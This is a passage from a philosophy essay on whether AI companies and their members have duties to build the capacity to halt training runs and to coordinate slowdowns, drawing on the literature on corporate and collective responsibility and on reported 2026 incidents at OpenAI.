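List's argument that organisations can make moral judgements is more persuasive than Pettit's. List argues that people can give an organisation procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them, and that whether a particular organisation has such procedures depends on how people designed it. Pettit argues that a company contradicts itself if it denies that it can make moral judgements, because it would need the concepts of right and wrong to say that it cannot tell them apart. But the statement shows only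 that whoever drafted it has those concepts.

Even an agent that meets all three conditions may have an excuse. Pettit mentions ignorance that the agent could not have avoided, physical obstacles, and pressure so strong that only a hero would have resisted it. An AI company could plead competitive pressure, which has some force as an excuse for not undertaking a long pause that its rivals do not join. It is a much weaker excuse for not deciding who may order a pause, because that decision takes little effort and gives competitors no advantage.

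### The argument from responsibility gaps

Suppose the three directors vote directly on whether to pause. They decide against it by two to one, and the model goes on to do serious harm. P and Q were both true. B had good reason to trust the safeguards, and C had good reason to think the model was below the threshold, so each made a reasonable mistake. But a majority of the directors accepted P and a majority accepted Q, and the company's own policy required a pause if both were true. If only individuals can be responsible, nobody seems to be responsible for the company's failure to put the two together.

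Pettit argues that such gaps are common. Employees who take part in a harmful act can often say nobody told them the likely effects, they were following an established practice, or they were afraid of losing their jobs. These are often good excuses. But if people accept them and also refuse to blame the company, blame becomes much less effective at preventing harm. People could then set up companies to do profitable but harmful things and largely escape the consequences. Pettit would hold responsible both the company and any individuals who have no excuse.

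French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane made a stronger claim, which Garrett (1989) calls "unredistributable corporate moral responsibility". They held that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be assigned to individuals, however much an investigator knows about what each of them did.

List, who is on Pettit's side, points out an obvious weakness in the argument from gaps. The fact that gaps exist and are undesirable does not show that organisations are responsible, because morality might simply have gaps. The argument gives people a motive for holding companies responsible, and perhaps a good reason for the law to do so, but whether a company is a suitable target depends on whether it meets the conditions for responsibility.

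In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins doubts that a group can fail in its duty while all its members fulfil theirs, and recommends tracing the failure back to individuals. Perhaps a director voted dishonestly or didn't think hard enough. If every director did well, perhaps the founders or managers designed a bad procedure. In the example, somebody made the foreseeable mistake of letting the board vote on pausing without comparing the result with its other votes.

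Collins thinks that if nobody could reasonably have done better at any stage, the company could not have done better either. In that case it had no duty to do better, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

Collins and Pettit disagree less than this suggests. Collins claims that at least one member will have failed in a duty, but she accepts that the member may not deserve blame. Suppose someone doesn't try to save a drowning child because he reasonably but wrongly believes that he would drown too. He has an excuse, but he still hasn't done what he ought to have done. So on Collins's account too, a company can fail in its duty without any member deserving blame. Her account adds that a company's failure always gives an investigator a reason to look for something a person should have done differently, often long before the harm occurred.

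### Why a duty may need less than blame

Some philosophers think that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt, which would seem to rule companies out. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can have something that plays the same role as guilt in a person's moral life, just as it can have something that works like a belief. They claim only that if this way of thinking makes companies agents, it can make them capable of guilt too. They admit that some readers will reject the whole approach because they find this conclusion so implausible.

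A defender of organisational duties can largely avoid this dispute, because the duty to build capacity concerns future action, while guilt is a response to what an organisation has already done. Björnsson and Hess themselves treat the capacity for guilt as a further requirement, beyond the ability to act freely and to recognise and act on moral considerations.

Collins argues that only something that can make decisions can have a duty, because nothing can have a duty it cannot fulfil. She reasons that anyone who fulfils a duty gains moral worth, that gaining moral worth requires acting for reasons that match what justifies the act, and that acting for such reasons involves a decision.

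The first step is doubtful. A man who repays a debt only because he fears a lawsuit has surely done his duty, though he earns little moral credit. But the conclusion is plausible without it, because there is no point in telling something what it ought to do if it cannot decide to do it. A company with a working board can decide what to do, whether or not it has anything like remorse.

This makes the duty easier to establish, but blame still matters. If a company ignores the duty, people will want to know what they may do about it, and the argument over guilt will return. They could still respond in ways that do not depend on guilt, such as regulating the company or replacing its managers.

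### What the members have to do

An organisation can only act through people, so its duty has to create duties for them. Collins rejects the view that they should simply do their jobs, because job descriptions may not mention the organisation's duty, and because the most powerful jobs, such as prime minister, are often the vaguest, so the people who hold them need more guidance.

Collins holds that when a group has a duty to bring about some result, each member has two duties. The first is to use their role, as appropriate, to get the group to assign tasks that would be enough to achieve the result. The tasks are enough if the plan would work in a high proportion of likely futures, and that proportion must be higher for more important duties. Once the group has assigned the tasks, each member's second duty is to use their role, as appropriate, to help bring about the result.

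Suppose an AI company has a duty to be able to halt any of its training runs within an hour. Before the company has a procedure for this, a director should put the matter on the board's agenda, and an engineer who knows that a run would be hard to stop should tell a manager. After the board has adopted a procedure, the engineer should keep the shutdown tools working, and the night shift should know whom to call. A recruiter may only need to check that nothing is required of her. Weightier duties, such as those to a family member, can override any of these.

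They also do not extend to actions that betray the member's role. Collins imagines that her university will sell its fossil-fuel investments only if a nearby competitor does, and that she is well placed to persuade the competitor. She could promise its vice-chancellor that, if the competitor sells, she will damage her own university by getting terrible ratings from her students. She might conceivably have a duty to make and keep that promise, but not as a member of her university, because she would be betraying her role instead of using it. Similarly, an engineer who secretly sabotaged a training run would not be carrying out a duty that came from the company, even if something else justified the sabotage.

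List's rough guide to who may share responsibility for what an organisation does includes the managers and officials who carry out its decisions, the directors, owners and even regulators who authorise them, and the founders or policymakers who designed the organisation. Collins adds that members with more power over the group usually deserve more blame if they fail.

Collins argues that a company's duty is more than a collection of its members' duties. Her example is a difficult sea rescue that only a team of lifeguards can perform. Each lifeguard can swim or drag a boat, but they will almost certainly fail unless the team has worked out beforehand who does what. The team can also make sure that if Sandra does not drag the boat to the water, Sandy will, so it controls whether the boat gets there without controlling which of them takes it. An AI company with an on-call rota has the same kind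 of control over whether someone will halt a dangerous run, and no single engineer has it.

### Becoming able to stop

The principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible seems to let organisations avoid a duty by staying incapable of fulfilling it. If no one in a company has the authority to halt a training run, the company cannot halt one, so perhaps it has no duty to.

Pettit rejects this argument. He imagines a company that admits it should not sell dangerous cars but says it has no means of policing its employees. He argues that if the company has the resources to create those means, it already has the capacity that matters. It can ask for more time on the first occasion, and perhaps the second, but it has no excuse in the long run. By the same reasoning, an AI company that discovers in January that nobody can stop its training runs may fairly ask for a few months to fix this,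 but if it still has no procedure for stopping them the following January, the company is at fault.

Collins reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has a duty to work in Syria during the war but has no procedures for operating there, so no member can use an existing role to do the work. Collins thinks the charity's duty then becomes a duty to create the missing roles, and that its members must use the positions they do have to get those roles onto its agenda.

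An organisation can therefore be obliged to redesign how it makes decisions. The company with three directors would need to choose in advance whether to vote on the facts or on the pause itself, and to check the votes against one another. It might also need to give one executive the power to halt a run overnight, name a deputy, and make sure both of them hear what junior staff notice.

Collins accepts that expecting founders to prepare for every circumstance would be too demanding, but this excuse weakens once people have pointed out a specific danger. After a failure, a group will often have a new duty to put things right, which can require its members to work to change its procedures. This duty arises whether or not anyone was to blame, so it would apply to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident even if everyone there had acted reasonably.

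Collins gives two accounts of an executive who does nothing because she reasonably but wrongly believes that her colleagues will not do their part. In the first, both the executive and the company fail in their duties, though the executive is blameless. Later, Collins suggests that such beliefs can prevent the company's duty from arising. The difference matters for AI companies, where a manager may well think it pointless to propose a stopping procedure that she expects nobody else to support. The first account is more convincing, because on the second a company could lose its duties through distrust among its staff that it could have repaired.

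List proposes that before an organisation is licensed to operate where the stakes are high, it should be legally required to show that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. By that standard, the company that ran the Herald of Free Enterprise should never have been allowed to run a ferry if it lacked those procedures. An equivalent rule for frontier AI would allow an organisation to train large models only if it had a working procedure for judging danger and acting on that judgement.

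These arguments work best for tools that an organisation can build for itself, such as a stopping procedure. An agreement with rivals requires their consent, so Pettit's reasoning that an organisation able to acquire a capacity already has it doesn't apply. A company or state can still have a duty to do its share of the work, such as offering terms and preparing its sites for inspection. But the frontier companies have no common board that could bear the duty to reach the agreement itself.

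## The view that only individual people bear the duty

Organisations can act only through people, and some philosophers conclude that only people can have duties, a view called individualism. For an individualist, "OpenAI ought to be able to halt its training runs" is shorthand for what OpenAI's directors, managers and engineers ought to do. The shorthand is convenient because outsiders rarely know who does what inside a company. But if OpenAI never becomes able to halt a run, an individualist will want to know which people should have made that possible.

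The duty is just as demanding when only individuals bear it. Some individualists expect a great deal of executives and think that talk of corporate responsibility lets them off too easily.

### Where acts and intentions begin

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez gave an early version of the argument in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983). He holds that an agent is responsible for an act only if the act originates in that agent. The agent must have formed the intention or plan behind the act, perhaps with help, and must have carried it out by moving a body under its direct control. A company has no mind to form intentions and no body to move. If a board approves a training run and an engineer types the command to start it, then on Velasquez's account the directors made the plan, the engineer carried it out, and the company itself did nothing.

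Defenders of group agency can reply that agents often act through others. A general, for example, is responsible for a bombardment even though only the gunners fire the guns. But Velasquez can answer that the general made the plan and gave the order himself, while a company can give an order only if someone gives it on its behalf.

The argument has a bigger limitation when applied to building capacity, because Velasquez sets aside acts brought about through negligence or omissions, and failing to build something is an omission. If nobody at a company ever writes a stopping procedure, there is no bodily movement to trace back to anyone. An individualist could reply that an omission belongs to whoever could have prevented it. But that reply bases responsibility on control, which defenders of group agency think companies also have.

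Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, later argued that a core argument for separate corporate agents rests on a mistake connected with the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A choir can be loud even if none of its singers is, but that doesn't make the choir an extra singer. Similarly, a board that holds a view most of its directors reject may be only its directors and a voting rule. Velasquez also thinks that people who attribute intentions to companies misunderstand "as-if" intentionality, the kind meant when people say that a river wants to reach the sea.

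List's case for group agents largely avoids the charge of fallacy, because he infers that a firm is an agent from how well this explains what it does. His case is more vulnerable to the charge that firms have only as-if intentions, since an explanation can be useful without being literally true. If Velasquez is right that firms have no real intentions, they cannot decide to do anything, so they cannot be blamed or have a duty to build anything.

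Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, supports individualism by analysing how people talk about groups. On his analysis, "the crew launched the lifeboat" means roughly that there was a launch and that each member of the crew, and nobody else, helped bring it about. The sentence can be true even if the crew is not itself an agent in addition to its members. Companies are harder to analyse because one person can act for everyone, as when a finance director signs for a loan. Ludwig explains such cases by rules that people have accepted, under which one person's signature counts as the group's.

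French would object that a company keeps its duties after its staff have left. An individualist can answer that many duties come with a job. A ferry captain must make sure the doors are shut, and when she retires that duty passes to the next captain. No permanent entity has to exist to carry it from one to the other. Ludwig's analysis therefore shows that people can talk sensibly about companies without believing in corporate minds, but it does not show that corporate minds don't exist.

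### Freedom and guilt

David Rönnegard, a philosopher of business, argued in 2015 that companies lack the autonomy a moral agent needs. In his view, even if a company has intentions, it cannot freely choose them, because they come from the people who run it.

*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* makes a similar objection. In an example it takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn makes the tree blossom as if it were spring. People can usefully describe the tree as believing that spring has come, but it is not a moral agent. Neither is a robot programmed to follow moral rules. People can use the rules to predict what the robot will do, but the robot does not use them to govern itself. The paper compares the premise-based procedure, in which a board votes on the facts and then draws the conclusion, to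 such a program.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts much of this about machines. A machine may choose between options, but its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires it chooses with. Courtenage compares it to a person who has an excuse because someone secretly manipulated them. People design companies too, but he thinks companies can still be responsible because free human beings continue to make the companies' decisions.

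This is a good answer to the comparison with a robot. If someone shows a board that nobody can halt a training run at night, the directors can see why that is dangerous and change the company's rules. But Rönnegard could agree and ask why this freedom should be attributed to the company rather than the directors. Courtenage has shown that a company can respond to moral reasons, but perhaps not that it does so as a separate agent. That would be enough to assign the company a task if its duties can rest on its directors' freedom. Otherwise, Rönnegard's objection rules out forward-looking duties for companies as well as blame.

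Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar, argues that it makes sense to blame only something that can feel guilt, and that companies cannot because they have no feelings. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can have a state that plays the same role as guilt, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks guilt must be painful.

Even if Sepinwall is right, her objection limits how people may respond to a company that has failed to act, and leaves open whether the company had a duty to act. A man who never feels guilt still ought to repay what he borrows, and his creditors may still sue him. So of these objections, hers does the least to weaken the case for a duty to build capacity.

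In *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, Miller (2021) argues that a company cannot feel moral pressure independently of its members, so somebody has to propose the vote that changes a bad policy. If everyone thinks of the duty as the company's, each person may expect someone else to act. This matters a great deal for preparation, because a missing stopping procedure causes no trouble on an ordinary day.

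### Whether people can fill the gaps

Pettit and others argue that without corporate responsibility, there would be nobody to hold responsible for some harms. John Hasnas, a legal philosopher, thinks these gaps are either illusory or harmless. A gap is illusory if a careful investigation would find somebody at fault. If nobody was at fault, it is hard to see what is wrong with blaming nobody, since the law can still make a company compensate the victims.

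This argument is persuasive about past harm but less so about a capacity that nobody has built, because compensation cannot replace an inspectorate that governments need and do not have. Hasnas could reply that the law can order companies to build what is needed, whether or not they have moral duties. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* likewise recommends treating corporate social responsibility as a political goal. But somebody has to pass the law, so this reply moves the duty to legislators and ministers.

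Miller offers a fuller way of finding the people at fault. In her main example, a carmaker is considering a cheaper ignition switch, and three engineers review it. One insists it is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and issue a single report, which the senior engineer writes. A design executive relies on the report, and the board, which has to defer to her, approves the switch by nine votes to one. The board later triples production, unaware that doubts are spreading among the staff, and six drivers die.

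Although nobody in this story decided to sell a dangerous car, Miller blames the people who set up the approval process. Under that process, there were too few reviewers, a majority could settle safety questions, dissent was left out of the report and nobody could appeal. She also blames the senior engineer, who did not reconsider despite his colleagues' doubts, and any engineer who had doubts but never tried to raise them outside formal channels.

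These people had to take unusual care because their positions let them do unusual harm. A motorist who buys one car part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously. If a manager orders a million of these parts, one will fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent.

People with enough knowledge and authority to change a group's rules have a further duty, which Miller calls caretaker responsibility. She compares it to parents' duty to keep a child's conduct within bounds until the child can do so alone. A caretaker may fail years before the harm occurs, so everyone present when it occurs can be blameless.

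Miller also thinks people must take more care as they learn. A plane crash caused by an unforeseen combination of faults may be excusable. If another plane crashes for the same reason, even at a different airline, somebody has probably been careless. By this standard, an executive at any frontier company who leaves tests unmonitored after the Hugging Face incident has a weaker excuse than OpenAI's executives had before it.

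Miller claims to fill most gaps, but not all. She imagines a dozen pilots who destroy a town because a typing error has tripled their bomb loads. Fog and jammed radios prevent them from seeing the damage or checking their orders, so the pilots may be blameless. An investigator who is certain that somebody failed could keep raising the standard of care until somebody falls short of it, and Miller's account offers only limited protection against this. The problem is smaller for a forward-looking duty, because people can agree on the standard before anything goes wrong.

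### Shielding executives and punishing the innocent

Individualists also worry that blaming a company protects the executives who caused the harm while hurting staff and shareholders who did not.

The OpenAI case shows how the shielding could work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 US House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, "OpenAI failed to monitor its tests" is true but leaves out the most important fact, that some people at OpenAI raised the problem and others set it aside.

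To show how blame could hurt the innocent, Miller returns to the engineer who thought the switch was unsafe and calls her Heroic. In this version, Heroic keeps warning her superiors, writes to board members and publishes a blog post about the switch, and her managers demote her. If the company is to blame and its members share that blame, some of it falls on her. Some also falls on the mailroom staff, who knew nothing about the switch and could not have changed the decision.

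A defender of corporate blame could say that members get only mild blame that does not reflect on them personally. Miller thinks that blame mild enough to be fair to Heroic would be too mild to make anyone fix the problem.

Hasnas makes a related objection to corporate punishment. A company pays a fine with money that would otherwise have gone to its shareholders or been spent on its business, so people who did nothing wrong lose out.

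Pettit can avoid much of this, because he would blame the company and also any individuals who have no excuse. His view doesn't require Heroic to share the company's blame. Paying for harm is also different from deserving blame for it. Even model parents may have to pay for a window their child broke, and Miller accepts that the law may make companies pay in the same way. So shareholders can bear a loss without being accused of wrongdoing. This reply deals with the unfairness better than with the shielding, since a regulator may still find it easier to fine a company than to prove what an executive knew.

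Hardly any of the unfairness applies to a duty to build something. A ferry company's shareholders pay for its lifeboats, and nobody thinks of that as a punishment. But giving the duty to a company still shields individuals, because the duty can go undone for years without anyone in particular having to explain why. Whoever assigns it should therefore also say which people must carry it out.

### What each person would owe

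Collins also gives duties to an organisation's members, but she derives them from the organisation's duty. An individualist holds that a director has to set up a stopping procedure because she can prevent serious harm, and that she would have to do so even if companies could not have duties.

The difference affects how far the duties extend. On Collins's account, an engineer's duties as a member of a company do not include betraying her role in it. An individualist can ask whether she should go outside that role, for example by telling a regulator about a danger that managers refuse to deal with. The answer depends on how serious the danger is, whether she has tried the proper channels and how much she would suffer for it. Her individual duty could also require her to keep a secret, since publishing the details of a security flaw might make things worse.

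Applied to frontier AI, Miller's account would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Person | What they would owe | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and chief executives | Decide who may halt a run, pay for monitoring, let outside assessors in, offer rivals terms for a joint slowdown | Honest reports from staff; rivals who accept the terms |
| Ministers and senior officials | Draft legal powers, find money for inspectors, open talks with other governments | Votes in the legislature; agreement from other states |
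| Safety staff | Look for gaps in monitoring, record findings so that others can check them, repeat warnings that managers ignore | Access, time and protection from reprisals |
| Engineers | Keep logs and shutdown tools working, report behaviour they cannot explain | A manager with the authority to act |
| Members of standards committees | Propose shared tests and measures, explain what the tests miss | Consensus on the committee |

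Directors and ministers owe the most, because they can change the rules everyone else works under. They also chose their positions, which makes it fairer to expect a lot of them. A caterer at an AI company probably owes nothing, even if she overhears executives discussing a dangerous model, unless she can influence what they do.

A duty attached to a job lasts only as long as the job does. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The company said it had strong research leaders for each area, all reporting to its head of safety. Specialists inside existing teams may do the work just as well, but whoever reorganises such a team has a caretaker's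 duty to make sure someone is still responsible for each task, including any that fall between two areas.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Performing these duties can put a person's job at risk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

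OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt was then working for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

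In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Korbak said separately that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

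Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice problems. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

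The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and so do people who want outside evaluators in AI companies, because a company that expects leaks will not share much with evaluators. Working on safety does not entitle anyone to ignore reasonable rules. But if Korbak's account is correct, he lost his job over how he carried out a task OpenAI had given him.

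Korbak and colleagues also write in the letter that if OpenAI can suddenly dismiss people for conduct it treated as normal a month earlier, everyone who remains has to guess what is allowed. They say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are not neutral observers, but the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because it has not explained them. An employee who reasonably expects to lose her job for raising a concern has at least a partial excuse for keeping quiet.

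Individualists therefore need executives and legislators to make it safe for staff to do their duty. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would place little burden on OpenAI and would help it show when someone had broken them.

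### What one person cannot build

Balesni tried to build a small part of the capacity for restraint through his work on monitorability. According to the letter, that work could succeed only through extensive communication with people outside OpenAI. He could not have made another company agree to anything, however hard he worked.

The same is true of a system for monitoring chips. It needs engineers to design the equipment, officials to write the rules, data-centre owners to admit inspectors and governments to accept one another's findings. No single person can do all of this, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So an individualist cannot say that any one person has a duty to build the system.

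Giving each person a duty to do a share of the work may not be enough, because the shares may be useless separately. Suppose a system needs ten people, and each is 90 per cent likely to do their part, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35 per cent. Each also has a reason to hold back, because nobody wants to work for a year on equipment that no inspector will be allowed to install. If they all reasonably expect the others to do nothing, the system may never be built, and each may have an excuse for not contributing.

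Miller's caretakers can solve much of this problem inside a company. A chief executive can assign the ten tasks, check on progress and replace anyone who drops out, and she is at fault if she doesn't. A minister can do something similar within a department. Neither can assign tasks to a rival company or a foreign government. They can propose terms, ask what others would accept and promise to do their part if enough others do theirs. An individualist can reasonably say that they ought to do so. But nobody has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors together, so the people who run these companies, and their governments, would first have to create a body that does.

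## The view that the duty falls on a group that has yet to be organised

The leading AI companies could probably slow frontier development together, especially if the US and Chinese governments backed them. But they have no shared way of making decisions, so as a group they are not an agent, and none of them could build a system of mutual checks alone.

Several philosophers think that somebody has a duty even before the group is organised. Some say that each member must help to organise it, and others say that the members already share a duty to do what they could do together. For frontier AI, the members could be companies and states or, for an individualist, the people who run them.

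### Strangers who could have helped

The philosopher Virginia Held opened the debate in 1970 with her paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In her example, strangers on a subway train watch one passenger strangle another. Several of them could overpower the attacker together, and anyone can see that they should. Held thinks that if they all stay in their seats, they deserve blame as a collection, although they never formed a group. Much of the literature still focuses on this example, as Schmid notes in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*.

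Another of Held's cases is closer to the position of AI companies. Passers-by find a man under a collapsed building. They could free him in several ways, but they cannot agree on one, and he dies. It seems unfair to blame them for not using a particular method, since none was obviously right. Held thinks they may still deserve blame for not organising themselves into a group that could choose one.

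AI companies disagree about how to measure progress and who should check safety claims. Held's reasoning therefore gives little reason to blame them for not adopting a particular pacing scheme, but it could be a reason to blame them for having no way to choose one.

Schmid thinks strangers who never form a group can still deserve blame if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. By that test, the employees' statement in July counts against the companies. Senior people at several of them signed a description of what was missing, so those companies would struggle to claim later that nobody had noticed.

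### A duty to organise

Collins holds that only agents can have duties, so on her view an unorganised group has none. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she proposes that each individual instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a body that can act. Once that body exists, it has the duty to do what the individuals could not do separately.

AI companies would start with modest tasks. Each would take part in talks through someone with real authority, say which outside body it could accept as an inspector, and answer the others' proposals. If the companies then set up a joint body with a procedure for making decisions, that body would have a duty to get the monitoring done.

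Collins divides groups into three kinds in a later book, which Gendreau (2020) reviews in *Group Duties*. A collective has shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions, and is the only kind of group that can have duties. A coalition has shared goals but no such procedure, and a combination has neither. Members of a coalition should do their part in a joint plan, presuming that the others will do theirs. Members of a combination should each do the best they can, given what they expect the others to do.

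It therefore matters whether AI companies are a coalition. They looked more like one after 12 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. But a few supportive posts are weak evidence of a shared goal, and a company that wrongly assumed its rivals shared that goal could slow down while they sped up.

Frank Hindriks (2019) argues in *The Duty to Join Forces* that when people can prevent a harm only by acting together, each of them often has a duty to approach the others, convince them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort with them.

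These duties rest on being able to help, so they could also fall on a government with no frontier AI company of its own. Elizabeth Kahn bases a similar duty on causing the problem. She holds that people whose separate acts add up to a harm must organise to prevent it, because otherwise they will keep contributing to it. Her argument seems to fit the competitive pressure that AI companies put on one another. It fits less well when one company's model causes a disaster, since the other companies may have contributed little to it.

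### Duties that people already share

Bill Wringe, Gunnar Björnsson and Anne Schwenkenbecher argue that people can share a duty without forming an agent. Wringe distinguishes the group that has an obligation from the people to whom it is addressed. A whole population may have the obligation, even though only its members can act on it. Björnsson thinks several people share an obligation to prevent a harm if each of them caring as much as they should would lead them, in the normal way, to prevent it.

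Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) discusses a real event in Perth, Australia, where a man became stuck between a commuter train and the platform. The train would have crushed him if it had moved. Dozens of people on the platform pushed together, tilted the train and freed him. None of them could have done it alone, and they had not organised themselves into a formal group first. Schwenkenbecher thinks they had an obligation to help him together.

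Schwenkenbecher accepts that an unorganised crowd is not a group agent, but holds that its members can have a joint obligation if they have reason to believe that a joint effort would work best and can each find a part that fits with the others' parts. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, her reply to Collins, she argues that what people know matters more than which kind of group they belong to. Petersson's *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* still requires agency, but in a weaker form that some loosely structured groups can meet even when they do nothing.

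Collins and Schwenkenbecher would give people on the platform much the same advice, which is to push and shout for others to push. Their accounts differ when the task is slow and complicated. They would have roughly these results for AI companies.

| Account | If no company proposes a joint body | If one company proposes a body and the rest refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Collins | Each company fails in its own duty to organise, but no duty to restrain AI jointly exists yet | The proposer has done its part for now, and the others have not |
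| Hindriks | Each fails to approach the others | The proposer must keep trying while the prospects are good enough |
| Kahn | Each fails, because its own work adds to the danger | The proposer is still adding to the danger, so it must keep trying |
| Schwenkenbecher | The companies may also fail in a shared duty to restrain AI, if they could see how to combine their efforts | The shared duty goes unmet, though the proposer may be blameless |

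Collins's account suits the building of capacity better, because AI companies cannot yet see what each of them would have to do in a joint slowdown, whereas the commuters could see where to push. Schwenkenbecher once opposed the idea of large-scale collective obligations but now defends it with qualifications. On her current view, many people can only contribute to efforts that others have started. The chief executives of the frontier companies, unlike most people, could start such an effort.

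### Two companies and a monitor

A simple game shows why the companies might need to build a monitor before they restrain themselves. Companies A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for A, then for B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term that Axios used in July for the AI companies' position.

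Suppose the companies accept a monitor that catches a racing company half the time, and the penalty for being caught is 3. The penalty then reduces a racing company's payoff by 1.5 on average.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 2.5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and loses 0.5 by racing. Restraint is now A's best choice whatever B does, even though the monitor misses half of all cheating.

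Racing was worth 1 more than restraint in both columns of the original game, so the monitor deters racing if the average penalty is more than 1. With a penalty of 3, it must catch cheating more than a third of the time to do so. With no penalty, even perfect detection would not change what the players do in this game.

A duty to build the monitor first is easier to defend than a duty to restrain alone. A company that restrains alone may end up with 0 and leave its rival free to race. If it helps to build the monitor, it can expect 3 instead of 1, so it gains as long as its share of the cost is less than 2.

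The companies may still fail to build the monitor. Suppose it costs 3. If they split the bill, each ends up with 1.5, which is better than racing. If A pays for everything, A ends up with 0, which is worse than racing, so neither company will build it alone. They need to agree on how to share the cost before they can agree about AI, and a duty to organise would roughly require them to seek that first agreement. B must also accept the penalty, or a government must impose it.

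The result depends heavily on how much a company values racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10, a monitor that catches cheating half the time would need a penalty of more than 14. Executives who expect the winner of the race to dominate the world economy may well value it that highly. But executives who fear a disaster might value racing alone at only 2, because they would suffer from the disaster too. Each company would then do best to show restraint if the other did, though it would still do best to race if the other raced. A monitor with no penalty might be enough for those companies, because each would mainly need to know that the other was showing restraint. Anthropic's conditional statement about slowing down suggests preferences of this kind.

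Racing also becomes the best reply again if the monitor wrongly accuses a restrained company more than one time in six. The game leaves out later rounds, in which each company could punish the other's racing by racing in turn. This could make a formal penalty unnecessary, unless the first company to win gains so much that there is no later round.

The game's most serious omission is everyone other than the two companies. A third company, perhaps in another country, could race while A and B restrain. The payoffs also cover only the two companies' interests. The public may lose far more than they do if both race, and may also lose something from a slowdown that delays useful products. A duty to build the monitor has to rest mainly on those wider effects. The game shows only that the duty need not require the companies to act against their own interests.

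### What the companies have organised so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' outputs. So these rivals can organise when they want to, but sharing this information protects their revenue, while a slowdown might reduce it. For the Forum to become the body that Collins describes, its members would have to give it a procedure for deciding how fast to develop AI.

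In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a possible role for the Forum. In their scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. The Forum is one of several bodies that could pass on the warning or check that developers comply.

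Alaga and Schuett's scheme has four versions. Each developer could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure; the developers could sign an agreement; they could all hire the same auditor; or the law could require them to pause. Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. Held's passers-by needed a procedure to settle questions of this kind.

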